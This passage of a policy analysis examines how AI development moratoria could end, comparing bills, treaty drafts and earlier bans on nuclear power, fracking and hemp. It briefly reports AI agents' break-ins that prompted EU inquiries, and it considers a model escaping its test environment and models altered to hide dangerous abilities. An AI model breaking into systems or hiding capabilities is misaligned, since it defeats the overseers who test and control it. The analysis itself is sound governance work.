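The terms for ending the halt are much less exact. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development can proceed without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse. The agreement would have no expiry date, but members could relax it gradually, because a technical body could revise the limits and exempt work it considered safe, such as medical AI. This seems more realistic than ending the halt on a single day, because inspections could continue while the limits rose. But the technical body could also loosen the halt well before anyone had shown that superintelligence was safe,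 so much would depend on who controlled that body.

Under the draft treaty, a country could leave after a year's notice, as with many arms-control treaties. During that year it would have to help the other members confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. This goes much further than the notice required by the 1963 nuclear test ban. It would also be hard to enforce, because a government that had decided to leave in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. To address this, the draft would let members take action against any country that tried to build it, whether or not that country belonged to the treaty. That might deter a small country, but taking action against the United States or China could lead to war.

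An earlier research agenda from the same institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), uses a slightly different test. It recommends first building an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work around the world. Governments would then use the switch to halt the most advanced work until there was justified confidence that going ahead would not cause a catastrophe.

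The word "justified" makes this different from a test of agreement. Scientists might all be confident for bad reasons, perhaps because most of them worked for AI companies. A small group might also have a sound proof that its colleagues had not yet accepted. A government applying the test would have to examine the evidence, or appoint people to do so, rather than just count opinions. This test is better in principle but harder to apply when the judges come from rival states.

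### From six months to scientific consensus

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The institute called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

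"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months. Companies and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would ensure compliant systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It seems unlikely that anyone could have met that standard in six months, and the letter did not say what should happen if they failed. Governments would presumably have faced heavy pressure to let work resume after six months, because the duration was the only exit term that anyone could measure.

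No major company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No government imposed a moratorium either, so there is no evidence of how a six-month pause would have ended.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement that set no end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would do it safely and controllably. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories.

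The two requirements set a minimum. A government could keep the prohibition even if it found both satisfied, and the statement does not require it to check. The public requirement is unusual because most exit conditions concern only safety. Under it, a technology could pass every safety test and stay banned because people did not want it. Superintelligence could change everyone's life, so it is hard to argue that only experts should have a say, though some people will consider this unfair to developers. A vote in parliament would probably be the simplest measure of public support.

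*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, has a longer timetable. Miotti runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill. In the first stage, governments would prevent superintelligence for 20 years by banning the most dangerous work, including AI that improves other AI, and licensing other advanced systems. They would then create international bodies to enforce common limits and run a shared research laboratory. In the last stage, scientists would develop ways to build powerful AI that people could reliably control.

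The plan aims to prevent superintelligence from arriving for 20 years, but its licences and international limits would not automatically expire after that. The replacement regime would therefore operate for years before anyone considered lifting the prohibition, giving officials time to find its faults. But the plan would require countries to agree on far more than any legislature has so far accepted, and a disagreement in one stage could delay all the later ones.

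The shared laboratory might also solve a problem that the British draft leaves open. People cannot learn how to make AI near the prohibited level safe if nobody may do research on it. Wansley wanted agencies to run experiments during a moratorium for much the same reason. However, a laboratory accident with dangerous AI could cause the catastrophe that the moratorium was meant to prevent.

### Are the conditions too vague?

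Critics often object that conditions such as "broad scientific consensus" could never be met. The wording doesn't specify which scientists count, how many have to agree or how safe they must think the technology is. Opponents of the technology could always find a few dissenters and say the consensus was not broad enough, so a moratorium that sounds temporary would be permanent.

A drafter could deal with some of this by adding numbers. A law could, for example, define consensus as at least 90 percent of AI researchers putting the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 1 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent put that chance at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was worded. At most 62 percent therefore put it below 10 percent, and no more than that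 could have put it below 1 percent. The field was far from meeting the test, but a numerical test would at least let anyone measure the gap.

Measuring researchers' agreement with a survey would bring other difficulties. Companies employ many of the researchers who would respond, and some stand to become very rich if the moratorium ends. Answers also vary with the wording of the question, as they did in 2023. Even if nearly all researchers agree, they can be wrong about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

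Supporters of such conditions can reply that a fixed date is worse because it rewards waiting. A company that knows when a moratorium will end can spend the time buying chips and planning its next training run. It doesn't have to help write safety rules, and it can lobby against them. Legislators who dislike regulation only need to block every bill until the date arrives. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended in roughly this way. If the moratorium instead ends only when a condition is met, a company that wants to resume has to help meet it, for example by paying for safety research.

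This is a good argument against relying on a date alone, but a much weaker one for a condition that nobody is responsible for judging. People who want the moratorium to last forever can also gain by waiting, and a vague condition lets them do so without saying what evidence would change their minds. If Congress or Parliament wants a permanent ban, it would be more honest to enact one, as the Sanders and Casar bill would for superintelligence.

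The signatories of a public statement can fairly say that they wanted to show agreement on a direction among many different people, not to draft a law, and that fewer people would have signed a page of definitions. A legislature could add the missing detail by appointing an expert panel, like the British one on mitochondrial donation, to list the experiments still needed. Superintelligence would be much harder to assess, because a failed experiment could harm the whole population, whereas a few failed experiments with embryos could not. But a panel could still publish a list of what it needed to know, and both sides could see whether the list was getting shorter.

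The table below compares the exit terms. The default, in the last column, is what would happen if the condition was not met or the replacement was not ready.

| Proposal | Exit condition | Who decides | Replacement regime | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bill, ban on superintelligence | None | Congress, by repealing it | None | The ban continues |
| US bill, pause on advanced AI | A department is running, with rules and model reviews | Unclear, possibly the department | Charters for companies and approval before deployment | The pause continues |
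| US data-centre moratorium | Congress enacts a law protecting the public from AI's dangers | Congress, or a court in a dispute | Whatever that law contains | The moratorium continues |
| British bill (ControlAI's draft) | None in the provisions on the ban | Parliament, by passing a new act | None for superintelligence | The ban continues |
| MIRI's draft agreement | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Member states, with a technical body that revises the limits | Higher limits, probably with continued inspections | The halt continues for countries that stay in |
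| MIRI's research agenda | Justified confidence that development will not cause a catastrophe | Governments together, by a method still to be agreed | Probably the same monitoring system | The halt continues |
| 2023 letter | At least six months, and audited safety protocols | Companies and outside experts | The shared protocols | Unclear after six months; a government moratorium if companies refused to pause |
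| 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | None named | The prohibition continues |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years, then reliable methods of control | Governments and new international bodies | Licences and international limits, already in force | The limits stay in force |

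## How AI differs from technologies banned earlier

Anyone who writes an exit condition for an AI moratorium has to guess what would happen right after it ended. Earlier bans on hemp, nuclear tests and recombinant DNA help with that guess only where AI resembles those technologies, and in several ways it doesn't. Some of the differences affect how likely a regulatory gap is. Others affect how much could happen during a gap without changing its length.

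### Laws that would apply from the first day

When Congress legalized intoxicating hemp sweets in 2018, it had written no rules for the companies that would make them. By contrast, if a moratorium on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) had ended in early December 2026, developers would have resumed work under at least two sets of binding rules written for such models, with another due in January.

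| Law | In effect from | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers a year later | Normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
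| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Both states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois also has a statute on frontier developers, but its effective date needs to be checked in the published act before it can be counted as a control.

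None of these laws makes a developer get permission before training a model. The state laws mostly require companies to say what they will do about safety and then hold them to it. The EU has stronger powers. Since August, it has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's AI Office has started by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by their agents, and sent a second round of questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek, relaying Bloomberg, expects formal investigations in December or January (*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI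 et Anthropic*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. After a moratorium is lifted, training would resume first and products might follow many months later. If the Act covers only models already on the market, EU law would do little to constrain developers in those months.

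The American laws have a different gap. The main US bill would pause systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, but the California and New York laws start at 10^26. If a court or a later Congress ended the pause before the planned charters existed, a company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and fall under neither state law.

Congress could also remove the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump has tried to override state AI laws by executive order, and the Justice Department joined a challenge to Colorado's. Colorado replaced its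 law with a weaker one before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Existing laws that seem secure when a moratorium begins may therefore be gone by the time it ends.

Voluntary accords between AI companies and the White House don't belong in the table because they aren't binding controls. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but it helps companies meet legal duties that apply whether or not they sign.

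Existing law makes a complete gap in oversight less likely for AI than it was for hemp or e-cigarettes. But the United States, where several leading developers are based, would still have no federal control.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

*Capability overhang* is progress that builds up unused during a pause and that developers could release quickly when it ends. With AI, the usual worry is that chips will keep improving while training stops, so a developer's first training run after the pause could use far more computing power than its last run before it. Capabilities might then jump to roughly where they would have been without the pause, and regulators prepared for the old models would face much stronger ones.

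Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for the same pattern in other technologies: a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then rapid catch-up driven by better inputs. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes his search through a database of 135 cost and production records and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all.

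The nearest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft during the pause, and the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite reach the old trend. Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also showed pauses followed by spurts, but these had technical causes. Alcohol was the only fully reversed ban he described, and he could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition.

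Heninger concluded that overhang is possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. He offered several reasons for its rarity:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the coalition that won a temporary ban often gets it extended.
- A ban frightens off investors and students, and talent returns slowly.
- Makers of an input lose a customer when its user has to stop, so the input improves more slowly too.

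He also pointed to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters hope lighter regulation would cut costs perhaps tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold fall that a full return to the old trend would imply.

His search is good evidence that catch-up growth is uncommon, but weaker evidence about lifted bans, since most of the products in his data were never banned. The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 looks rather like an overhang, because both militaries had tests they wanted to carry out. Bans sometimes end abruptly, as when Congress removed the hemp ban in a single day.

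The best argument that AI is an exception is that a pause on training would probably let companies keep selling the models they already have. They would keep their revenue and much of their staff, and go on buying chips to serve customers. A company could switch those chips to training on the day the pause ended, whereas car makers in 1940 had no stock of jet engines ready to use.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in his model that compute doubles every six months and that a company needs four times as much research compute to double its pace of progress (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*). If so, a company would have 16 times the compute after a two-year pause and could advance about four times as fast as when it stopped. A six-month regulatory gap would then allow about two years of progress at the old pace.

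Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) splits the effect of a pause that teaches developers nothing into two parts:

change in risk = extra exposure while waiting − exposure saved by passing later stages faster

If the danger of each advance rises in proportion to its speed, the danger avoided during a pause can offset the danger added by the rush afterwards. If danger rises faster than speed, the rush could leave people worse off than no pause at all. Nobody has measured which is true. Speed is a problem for oversight in either case, because agencies don't write rules any faster when the industry speeds up.

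Growing compute may also make a pause between countries less stable. Gan imagines a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly resumed work at the start of a mutual pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it cheated after two years, it would need less than six, so the leader would have to spend more on monitoring. In this example, the agreement stops being worth that expense after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The general pattern, that a pause becomes less stable as compute grows, is more believable. It makes a gap in oversight more likely, because a pause that collapses leaves no time to finish the rules.

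A wider pause would limit the build-up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines MIRI's draft agreement, which covers chips and research. If governments froze the supply of advanced chips and restricted research, developers would have little extra hardware and fewer new algorithms to use when the pause ended. This seems right, but companies could still serve existing models under that agreement, so plenty of chips would stay in use, and inspectors would have to supervise researchers as well as data centres. Governments would find such a moratorium much harder to agree on than a limit on training runs.

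### Thresholds that lose their meaning

A gummy with 12 mg of THC is as strong today as it was in 2018. But a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that once needed *C* operations needs *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. The table shows this for a capability that needs 10^25 operations at the start.

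| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The requirement falls tenfold in about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one. A regime that began after a two-year pause and covered only systems above 10^25 operations would therefore miss models as capable as those the pause had stopped.

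Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure as the historical trend in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They add that progress is sometimes much faster and may come with little warning. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of roughly 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Sixfold is a fast case, just above that range. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for dangerous skills falls.

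A moratorium might slow the trend. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some improvements can only be confirmed in large training runs, which would be illegal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also notes that few people can currently push the frontier forward, so losing some of them to other fields would matter. But the paper predicts that AI will automate much of this research, and existing models could keep helping with it during a pause. Drafters would take a large risk by assuming that the decay would stop altogether.

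AI would also keep improving under a limit on training compute, because data and algorithms would still get better, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Fixed dates in legislation have a similar problem. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objected to a federal proposal to block state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI." If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold in that time.

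### Detection, competitors and copying

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for an international halt. Critics whose work Hatz reviewed object that AI is software and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond. One author in the review, Mauricio Baker, thinks verification could be manageable if inspectors focus on chips. That is plausible for the largest training runs, which need big data centres with a lot of power. It is less plausible for small experiments, and hidden chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation that inspectors could detect.

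The table compares AI with three earlier cases.

| | Nuclear tests | Recombinant DNA | Hemp products | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect the activity? | Usually, except small underground tests | Rarely | Easily, in shops | Large training runs probably, research and small runs rarely |
| How many actors? | A few states | Hundreds of laboratories | Thousands of businesses | A few leading developers, and more as costs fall |
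| How strong is commercial pressure? | Weak | Weak at first | Strong soon after repeal | Strong before any ban |
| How fast could it spread? | Over years | Over months or years | Over months | Almost at once, if a developer releases a model's weights |

The small number of leading developers is the most helpful of these differences. A regulator with 20 inspectors could oversee five companies on the first day, but not Thailand's 18,000 cannabis shops. This advantage shrinks as AI development becomes more efficient and smaller companies can afford the same capability.

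Commercial pressure works against oversight of AI, because AI companies are already rich enough to lobby against the rules that replace a ban. Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead that slow regulation could easily erase. He also cites one large data centre that took only about four months to build, so a country outside an agreement could become a serious competitor fairly quickly.

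The speed of copying makes a gap in oversight more dangerous for AI, though not more likely. Congress can order hemp sweets off the shelves eight years late and expect most shops to comply. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model during a two-month gap, people around the world could keep copies, and no later law would recover them all. For this reason, Vermeer warns against relying on controls over software or model weights. A snap-back clause could stop new training but could not withdraw a model that was already public.

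### What past restraint can teach

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, examines technologies that people delayed or gave up. It counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which supports Heninger's point that legal doubt alone can deter investment.

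Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works, because failed treaties are better known than weapons nobody built. This is a useful correction, but the restraint in his cases had many causes, including cost, bureaucratic feuds and doubts about whether a device would work. Only a few cases reflect real concern about danger, and these are the best precedents for a moratorium, since the others mostly show that governments drop projects they no longer want.

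He named three features that helped states or institutions hold back on their own. The technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. He judged all three to be weak or absent for AI. The first two still are, since companies sell each new model and several compete to build the next.

Genetic engineering offers an encouraging precedent and a discouraging one. Researchers kept to the recombinant DNA pause, but they were a small community discussing a fairly narrow question of laboratory safety. Editing the genes of human embryos raised wider ethical questions and involved more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited babies, against his country's rules, and Vermeer notes that other researchers had known and did not stop him. When prominent scientists then called for a global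 moratorium, many of their colleagues opposed it.

Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks. AI looks more like embryo editing than recombinant DNA in this respect, so the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA is probably too optimistic a precedent for voluntary agreement on AI. Vermeer allows that an incident that made the dangers obvious could change the outcome.

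A more basic weakness of historical comparisons is that nobody can rerun the Cold War with different treaties. Hatz accepts this but argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance by showing which policy would fail. That argument works well for designing restrictions but less well for ending them, because there are few precedents. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

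Maas's judgement that AI lacked the public aversion that had helped to stop other technologies now looks dated. He wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters in one exit poll for the November 2026 elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Many of them may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than superintelligence. Even so, a legislature that lifted an AI moratorium without replacing it would have to justify this to voters who are paying attention, which Congress hardly had to do with hemp.

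## Drafting the end of an AI moratorium

A legislature that pauses AI development can write the terms for ending the pause into the same act. Several drafting devices would have prevented gaps in oversight like those that followed earlier bans, but each can fail. Two moratoria with written exit conditions went wrong in opposite ways. In California, nobody has met the condition in 50 years. In Australia's Northern Territory, the government declared every condition met even though its own overseer had told it that not all of them were.

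### A condition that someone can meet

The basic method is to end the ban when the new rules are in force instead of on a fixed date. If the regulator is late, the ban lasts longer and no regulatory gap opens, as with mitochondrial donation in the UK. The act needs the words "in force" because a government can publish rules months before anyone must obey them. It should also require the rules to include at least a licensing duty and a penalty. Otherwise a minister could end the ban by issuing a short rule on record-keeping.

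This fails if the people who want the ban to end cannot meet the condition. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission, which licenses large power plants, found that a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste had been approved. The approval had to come from the federal government. According to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), the utility PG&E had hoped to build ten plants along the coast. It challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. The court held that only the federal government may judge a plant's safety but that a state may judge its economics, and a plant's cost was uncertain while nobody knew how its waste would be disposed of.

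The condition may have looked achievable. Federal law later required the government to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. *AB 2647* (2026), from the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, recounts that legal, technical and managerial problems then delayed the project and that the Energy Commission has never made its finding. California could not open a federal waste site itself, and the federal government loses little if California goes without new reactors.

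The state legislature could have changed the condition, but it has repeatedly declined to. The Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* reports that a 2008 bill to replace the moratorium with a ban on plants in earthquake zones died in committee. An exemption for small reactors failed in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025), and the Sierra Club, which supports the moratorium, says an Assembly committee blocked another in April.

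ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported in May that a third bill, AB 2647, would originally have ended California's nuclear moratorium, but lawmakers changed it to require a study instead. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028, to assess new nuclear plants and recommend changes to the law. The moratorium is still in force. Diablo Canyon, the state's one working nuclear plant, is exempt but must close by 2030.

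Supporters of the moratorium can fairly say that the waste still has no permanent disposal site, so the condition is working as intended. The law may also have prevented few plants, since utilities elsewhere in the United States ordered hardly any reactors after the 1970s. But the conditional pause has lasted half a century and discouraged even the study of alternatives. The sponsor of AB 2647 complained that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 energy modelling because of the moratorium, and the new act expressly allows agencies to evaluate nuclear power despite it. New Jersey and Kentucky have been readier to change course, and both have rewritten similar requirements on permanent waste disposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

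An AI moratorium that lasted until other countries signed a treaty would have the same weakness. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is safer because it depends on a department that Congress can fund itself. Any AI moratorium should also expressly permit the research needed to meet its exit condition.

### Who certifies the condition

A minister who wants to end the ban may declare the rules adequate too early, and a regulator that certifies its own readiness is judging its own work. An independent body can prevent both problems if the act gives it the final decision, but in the Northern Territory the independent body could only advise.

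The Northern Territory's government announced a moratorium on fracking in September 2016 and set up an inquiry led by a judge, Rachel Pepper. In March 2018 the inquiry concluded that the risks would be acceptable if the government carried out all 135 of its recommendations. The government accepted them and lifted the moratorium in April, but allowed exploration to resume only in July 2019, after completing the 31 recommendations the inquiry wanted in place first. It promised to finish the rest before approving any production, according to a summary by the law firm Clayton Utz, *Further petroleum amendments to commence to implement Northern Territory Fracking Inquiry recommendations*.

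David Ritchie, who had sat on the inquiry panel, checked the work as independent overseer. His post ended on December 31, 2022, as the Northern Territory Government's *Independent oversight* notes. In May 2023 the Northern Territory Government's *Scientific Inquiry into Hydraulic Fracturing Final Implementation Report* said that all the recommendations had been implemented. (It counted 138, because it had split three of them in two.)

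Two months earlier, Ritchie had told the chief minister that important parts were missing. His letter, *Progress on the Implementation of Recommendations from the Final Report* (Ritchie, 2023), identified two main failures:

- The Territory and national governments were supposed to "seek to ensure" that its shale gas caused no net increase in Australia's emissions. They had made no progress on a system that would let the public see which cuts elsewhere offset the gas.
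- The government was supposed to complete a comprehensive assessment of the industry's effects on Aboriginal culture before approving production. The pandemic and a late start had left too little time to build trust with remote communities, and Ritchie judged that the risks remained unacceptable.

The government counted all 135 recommendations as carried out before production, while Ritchie counted at most 133. Other critics listed more unfulfilled recommendations. The Environmental Defenders Office's *NT government failing spectacularly on Pepper Review recommendations* (2023) pointed out that a national law protecting water did not yet cover shale gas. The Australian parliament extended the law to cover it that December.

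The wording explains part of the disagreement, since a government can claim to have sought something without achieving it. The recommendation on the cultural assessment left no such loophole, because the assessment "must be completed", but Ritchie could not stop the government from going ahead.

The government also amended the law so that, once it had completed the recommendations, companies could sell gas from test wells without the production licence they had previously needed, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Northern Territory to amend oil and gas laws*. *Letter re Petroleum Legislation Amendment Bill* (2022) objected that a company could sell large volumes for a long time while avoiding the duties attached to a production licence, including agreements with landholders and Traditional Owners. The inquiry had warned of this risk, which it called "exploration creep".

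Tamboran Resources won the first approval under the new provision in 2025, according to Rigzone's *Beetaloo Pilot Project to Start Gas Sales in Q3, Tamboran Says* (2026). Its joint venture has agreed to supply the Territory's government for an initial nine years, which is a long time for a test. BNN Bloomberg's *Australia’s new shale basin Beetaloo sends first gas to market* (2026) reports that the first gas went to Darwin on September 1, 2026. An AI company could similarly sell a new model to millions of people as a research preview, so an AI act should apply its conditions to any paid or public use, whatever the company calls it.

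A certifier with a veto can also fail, because it may never be satisfied or politicians may leave its seats empty. To reduce the risk of endless refusals, the act can require the certifier to answer by a deadline and, if it refuses, to list exactly what is missing. To reduce the risk of empty seats, the act can keep members in office until their successors take over.

### Stages, reports and snap-back clauses

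Lifting a ban in stages, starting with the least dangerous work, lets the regulator make its early mistakes on a small scale. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, makes a similar case for small regulatory experiments, which give quick feedback and limit the damage from failure. Stages fail if the legislature fixes their dates in advance, because the next stage then begins even if the last one went badly. Stages defined by training compute also need regular adjustment.

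Reporting duties should apply during the ban and continue after it. An AI act could require developers to report large training runs, chip purchases and safety incidents from the first day of the pause, with no expiry date. The regulator would then know who was able to resume, and researchers would have figures from before and after the ban was lifted. These duties do little if nobody checks the reports, and they are easier to remove from a code of practice than from a statute. In *Changes to onshore gas code surreptitiously released last week*, the Greens, a party that opposes fracking, say that a new Northern Territory code dropped the duty to tell landowners about significant leaks from wells on their property.

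A snap-back clause restores the ban automatically after a specified event, so legislators don't have to assemble a majority during a crisis. (The American nuclear testing law of 1992 worked the other way, and a foreign test ended the ban permanently.) Outsiders must be able to verify the triggering event, such as a model breaking into a computer system outside its test environment. A vague trigger such as "a serious threat to safety" would lead to months of litigation. The clause also gives companies a reason to hide incidents, because one report could close the whole industry. Applying the restored ban first to the company responsible, for a limited period, would weaken that incentive.

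### Staff, fees and a fallback licence

A regulator can hire and train staff during the pause if it has money. An annual levy on large developers, based on how much computing power they own, would work better than application fees, since nobody can apply while the activity is illegal. The levy should continue at the same rate after the pause ends, so that the regulator's income doesn't depend on either prolonging the pause or granting licences.

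A regulator with enough money can still lack expertise. A few dedicated officials did much of the work on the Northern Territory's reform, and Ritchie warned that the new system depended on retaining their knowledge. No department had the people to carry out the cultural assessment. An AI regulator would probably also struggle to hire people who can test advanced models, because the companies it regulates pay them so well.

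A fallback licence would keep some oversight in place if a court struck down the ban. If the ban ended for any reason before the full rules were in force, the act would allow the previously banned work only under a short list of conditions already written in the statute. These might include advance notice, outside testing and a ban on publishing the model's weights. An existing agency should be able to enforce them in case the court strikes down the new regulator as well.

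The fallback needs a separate legal basis from the ban, or a single ruling could end both, as one ended the federal alcohol codes in 1935. A separate basis won't help if the court decides the legislature has no power over AI training. The fallback's conditions will also become dated, since they are meant to sit unused for years.

### An invented pause, month by month

The country, agency and figures in this example are fictional. Five companies in the country train the most advanced AI models, and the largest model so far took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The legislature pauses all training runs above 10^25 operations and creates an AI Licensing Office with 120 staff. At $300,000 each, the staff cost $36 million a year, an average of $7.2 million per company. A separate readiness panel decides whether each stage can begin.

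| Month | What happens | Largest lawful training run |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −1 | The legislature debates and passes the act | No limit |
| 0 | The pause, the levy and the reporting duties start; an acting director named in the act takes office | 10^25 |
| 1 to 3 | The Office hires 30 people and collects its first reports on chips and data centres | 10^25 |
| 4 to 6 | It reaches 60 staff and asks researchers for evidence on test methods | 10^25 |
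| 7 | It proposes licensing rules | 10^25 |
| 8 to 10 | The public comments, and the Office reaches 90 staff | 10^25 |
| 11 | First trial reviews of models already on sale | 10^25 |
| 12 to 13 | The trial reviews continue; the Office lowers the limit to allow for better algorithms | 3 × 10^24 |
| 14 to 16 | It rewrites the weak parts of the rules and reaches 120 staff | 3 × 10^24 |
| 17 to 18 | Second trial reviews | 3 × 10^24 |
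| 19 | It publishes the final rules | 3 × 10^24 |
| 20 to 22 | The panel checks staff, rules and trial results, while companies prepare applications | 3 × 10^24 |
| 23 | The panel certifies stage 1 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 24 | The rules take effect and stage 1 begins | 5 × 10^25, with a licence |
| 30 | Stage 2 begins if the panel certifies it | 5 × 10^26, with a licence |
| 36 | Stage 3 begins if the panel certifies it; companies may apply to automate AI research | No fixed limit, with a licence |
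| 48 | The legislature must vote on any part of the pause still in force | Depends on the vote |

The limits assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Stage 1 should admit only models about as capable as the best ones from before the pause. After two years, such a model would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 5.6 × 10^25 operations,

which the Office rounds down to 5 × 10^25. A capability that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need about a ninth as many, so the licensing duty starts at 10^24. If the pause has slowed research, these limits are stricter than intended, and the Office can raise them.

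In each trial, two teams of reviewers separately examine the same ten models. Outside researchers have altered copies of four of them to hide a dangerous ability. In the first trial, the teams agree about six models and find one of the four hidden abilities. After the Office rewrites its test instructions, they agree about nine of ten new models and find all four hidden abilities, which meets the act's standard.

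The panel would be right to treat this as modest evidence, because reviewers who normally find half of such abilities would find all four about one time in 16. That is a good reason to start with models no more capable than the ones already in use, and to repeat the trials before stage 2.

If a court strikes down the pause in month 14, the fallback licence takes effect the same day. The Office has no final rules yet, but it has more than 90 staff and a year of reports on who owns the chips. It can enforce the fallback conditions while it finishes the rules.

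### If the rules are a year late

Suppose the first trials go so badly that the rules take effect in month 36 instead of month 24. The table compares three ways of ending the pause, leaving out the fallback licence. The fourth column uses Gan's assumptions, under which a company advances four times as fast after a two-year pause as before it.

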